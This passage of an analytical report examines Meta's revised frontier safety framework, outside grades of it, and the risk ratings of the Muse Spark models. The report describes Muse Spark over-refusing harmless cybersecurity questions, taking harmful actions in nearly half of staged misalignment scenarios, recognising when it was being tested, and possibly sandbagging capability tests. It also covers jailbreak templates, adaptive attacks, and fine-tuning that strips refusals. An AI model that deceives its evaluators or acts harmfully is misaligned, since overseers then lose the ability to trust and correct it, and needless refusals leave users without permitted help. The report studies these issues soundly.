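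The episode partly supports Meta's defenders, because it shows that a company can pause work even if its rule is about safeguards and doesn't use the word "stop". But such a rule also leaves a lot to the company's discretion. OpenAI chose which work to pause and for how long, and announced during the pause that it would revise the framework. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of frontier reinforcement learning runs before continuing them, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

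### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute ranked Meta fourth of nine companies in July 2026 and gave it a D+ overall, with 1.32 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which came out before the revision, had given Meta a D, with 1.10 points. Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-. The July index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it covers the new framework.

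Seven outside experts assigned the grades using 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their scores. They worked from public documents and a company survey, which Meta completed. The institute credited Meta with more detail on how it identifies and models risks, and recommended measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The French company Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models.

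Meta's higher grade is weak evidence that its commitment to halt became stronger. The safety-framework score combines risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance, and has no separate indicator for a promise to stop. Anthropic's score on the same measure rose from C+ to B- even though the report criticised it for retreating from its pause commitment. Meta's score could likewise have gained more from the added detail than it lost from the removal of "Stop".

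In July 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, gave Meta 22% and Anthropic, the highest scorer, 35%. Meta's score was for its 2025 framework, which still included the halt pledge.

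## Withholding high-risk models and the move away from open weights

In February 2025, CDO Magazine's *Meta Unveils AI Framework, Sets Boundaries on Release of High-Risk AI Systems* contrasted the framework with Mark Zuckerberg's long-standing support for open access to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in every field. The magazine reported that Meta considered both high-risk and critical-risk systems too dangerous for open release. This made the high tier sound stricter than it was, because Meta could release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* was more accurate, describing a plan to reduce risks to "tolerable levels".

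The contrast suggests a partial retreat from openness, though Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. When he announced in early 2024 that Meta would build general intelligence, he said it would "open source it responsibly" (Nover, *Why Meta opened up*). *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that later that year he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. It also reports that he said on a 2024 podcast that releasing a model openly might not be safe if AI capabilities changed significantly.

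In the framework, Meta turned this reservation into a written rule with tests, but said it still intended to keep releasing models openly. Meta retreated only from a promise that some of Zuckerberg's audience may have thought he had made.

### Why the high tier weighs most on open weights

Meta can meet its rule for high-risk models far more easily with a hosted model than with published weights. An openly released model has to stay at moderate risk even after a hostile user has trained it to stop refusing requests, and without the filters and monitoring that protect a hosted version.

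OpenAI addressed this problem in August 2025 by retraining its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, as an attacker might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another to solve hacking challenges. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High level for biological risk. The method estimates what an attacker could get out of the weights, so the estimate applies even if the attacker removes the model's refusals.

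Meta adopted a similar rule in 2026. Before Meta releases a model's weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, it will train the model in the relevant risk areas to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. When Meta judges whether the safeguards are strong enough, it will also consider attackers who can retrain the model. This is an improvement, because Meta had not tested malicious fine-tuning when it assessed Code World Model.

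Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also considers whether the outside world is ready for the model. The company, which itself publishes open-weight models, recommends releasing models in stages, supporting defenders, and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. Meta's 2026 framework takes a similar approach to cybersecurity. If a model reaches the danger threshold, Meta will study whether it helps attackers or defenders more, and consider giving defenders access that others do not get.

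### From Llama 4 to a closed Muse Spark

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after publishing the framework. The framework did not require a preparedness report with every frontier release until its 2026 revision. Later test results suggest Llama 4 was much less capable of practical biology than the models that followed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work with viruses, Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% and Muse Spark 49.7%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Maverick also scored zero on three of five computational biology tasks. The gap was small on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous biological knowledge, where Maverick scored 85.9% and Muse Spark 88.4%.

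In July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and helps individuals pursue their own goals. He wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Zuckerberg had made the same caveat on the podcast, but it now appeared in a statement of the company's strategy.

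Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta had set up the year before. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, but reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Meta put Muse Spark into its assistant, Meta AI, and planned a private preview for selected partners.

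Meta had good commercial reasons to keep Muse Spark closed. Ars Technica noted that Llama had received a middling reaction. Meta had since hired Alexandr Wang, now its Chief AI Officer, under a $14.3 billion deal, and Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* described pressure on American technology companies to show that their AI spending would pay off. Publishing a strong model lets competitors copy and adapt it. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that this mattered less to Meta because its business did not depend on selling access to models. That argument weakened in July 2026, when Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, which lets them build the model into their own software.

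Meta also had a safety reason to withhold the weights. It rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before mitigations, and some of the safeguards that lowered the rating would not work once the weights were public. But nothing in Meta's preparedness report shows that this was why it withheld them. Meta took the closed release as given and left malicious fine-tuning out of the tests because users would not have the weights.

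### How Meta rated the Muse models

The report on Muse Spark is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the model's launch. Meta published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) on 9 July, the day that model came out. Both reports describe models that would have been too risky to release without safeguards.

| Risk domain | Muse Spark before mitigations | Muse Spark 1.1 before mitigations | Both models after mitigations |
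|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

The high rating in chemistry and biology rested partly on 44 tasks that Meta developed with Faculty, an AI company, and other outside specialists. Each task represented a step at which an attacker without expert help would probably fail. Meta counted an answer as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on a marking scheme written by experts. Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks, such as planning an attack and avoiding detection.

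These results could understate or overstate the risk. The model had no tools or internet access, so a real attacker might get more out of it. But the experts disagreed about how to design and grade the tasks, and nobody knows whether scoring half the points would help anyone in practice. Meta concluded only that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack, and treated the model as high-risk on that basis, which is how a precautionary threshold should work. However, the assessment left out a full study of new kinds of biological weapon, which Meta put off until a future deployment required one.

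Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark on the first attempt, but completed none of ten attacks that required moving through several machines. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 92.9% on Cybench. Under the 2026 framework, a model that solves at least 75% of any category of simple challenges within ten attempts is provisionally high-risk until Meta has tested it on realistic ones. An example of a high-risk result is breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

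Muse Spark 1.1 scored below 1% on two much harder tests, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 26% on CyScenarioBench. Meta did not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high-risk, though it could have cited the model's low scores to argue for a moderate rating, and it added safeguards for the API.

### The numerical criteria

The 2026 framework includes a few example pass marks for safeguards and behaviour, which the Muse models met:

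| Test | What it measures | Example criterion | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Refusal of dangerous biology requests | At least 80% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure to lie | At least 40% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions in staged scenarios | At most 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% |

Meta also requires at least 40% of responses on BioTIER to be safe under each attack in a typical set. It tried five attacks on Meta AI, including requests disguised as poems or placed inside an encyclopedia article. In the worst case, Meta AI refused 92.6% of the time.

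The margins are impressive, but the tests are easy to pass. A system could pass the basic test while answering one in five dangerous biology requests, and the test under attack while answering three in five. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may set stricter ones for more capable models or riskier deployments. The limit for Agentic Misalignment is even more lenient. Muse Spark stayed within it despite taking harmful actions in nearly half the scenarios, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta applies the limits on honesty and misalignment only to models that reach certain capability levels.

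The five attacks were also easier to resist than a determined person would be, because each used a fixed template. On a broader test of forbidden content, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. The two results don't conflict, because the broader test was not specific to biology and used the model without the extra protections in Meta AI. In July, Meta reported that the attack success rate on a version of the same benchmark fell from 25.2% for the original model to 0.5% for Muse Spark 1.1.

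The safeguards made Meta AI less helpful to ordinary users. Muse Spark on its own refused 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while the faster version of Meta AI refused 30.3%.

The 98% BioTIER result comes from testing Meta AI, the complete product, and Meta cannot include all of that product's protections in a file of weights. The result supports releasing Muse Spark in an assistant, but it is not evidence that Meta could have safely published the model's weights.

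### When the model suspects a test

Apollo Research, an independent group that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising that it was being tested) that the group had yet observed. A model that suspects a test might behave better or hide an ability. Meta then found evidence that awareness had affected Muse Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. These were mainly outside tests whose materials were public, and none concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision. Meta also found that Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, compared with 2% from internal tests.

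Meta did not find sufficient evidence that Muse Spark was deliberately underperforming on the company's internal tests of dangerous capabilities, but acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that observing behaviour alone cannot rule this out. Hidden ability would not have changed the chemical and biological rating, which was already high. It would matter more in cybersecurity and loss of control, where Meta relied on the model's failures to justify a moderate rating. The problem may grow with later models. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 55.1% on a test of situational awareness, up from 29.3% for its predecessor.

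### The return of open weights

Meta began publishing weights again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model, distilled from the larger Muse and small enough to run locally. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk moderate or lower, according to the *Muse Glimmer 30B* model card. The same day, Meta said it would release the weights of a version of Muse Spark in the coming weeks, as eWeek reported in *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*.

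Zuckerberg defended the decision in an essay, arguing that if a few companies, institutions or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) includes responses from critics. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked how anyone could expect to control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open source, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

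The larger release came on 15 October, when Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had therefore kept the Muse Spark line closed for just over six months, delaying open release of its more capable models rather than giving it up.

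Meta's October announcement does not show whether the model's safeguards would survive further training, which is the main safety question. The delay could still have been a sensible form of staged release, in which Meta first learned from a hosted version that it could correct. Muse Spark 1.2 is the successor to Muse Spark 1.1, which was high-risk in chemistry and biology before mitigations. The only additional safeguard described in the announcement is extra safety training, yet on the same page Meta encourages developers to train the model further. If that training can undo the safeguard, the safeguard does not reduce the risk to moderate when someone wants to misuse the weights. Meta may have found a more durable solution or tested the model after hostile retraining, but the announcement describes neither.

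Meta said that the model met the release thresholds of its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a newer name than the one it used in April. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. Under the April framework, Meta would promptly update a preparedness report for changes such as a move from closed to open release. Meta published the weights before the full report, so outsiders could see the full evaluation only after the release could no longer be reversed.

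### The same models under the 2025 wording

Meta would probably still have released Muse Spark as an assistant under the older "Do not release" rule, since that rule, like "Deploy with mitigations" in the 2026 framework, allowed release once the risk was moderate. Until then, the older rule would have restricted access to a core research team. Under the 2026 framework, Meta instead gave early versions to a small percentage of users before the full launch, after a preliminary assessment and with chemical and biological safeguards active.

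It is less clear that Meta would have rated Muse Spark high-risk at all. The 2025 test measured uplift over existing resources, including other AI models. An unnamed open-weight model came close to Muse Spark on the 44 attack-related tasks, reaching the "possibly enabling" level on 8 of 15 chemical, 9 of 16 biological and 12 of 13 operational tasks. An attacker could therefore already get most of Muse Spark's help from a downloadable model. Meta could have used the argument it later made for Code World Model to rate Muse Spark moderate and publish the weights immediately.

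The 2026 test makes it harder to release open weights, because a model can no longer pass on the grounds that a rival is equally capable. Muse Spark Open therefore needed either safeguards that survive retraining or evidence that it was not dangerous without them.
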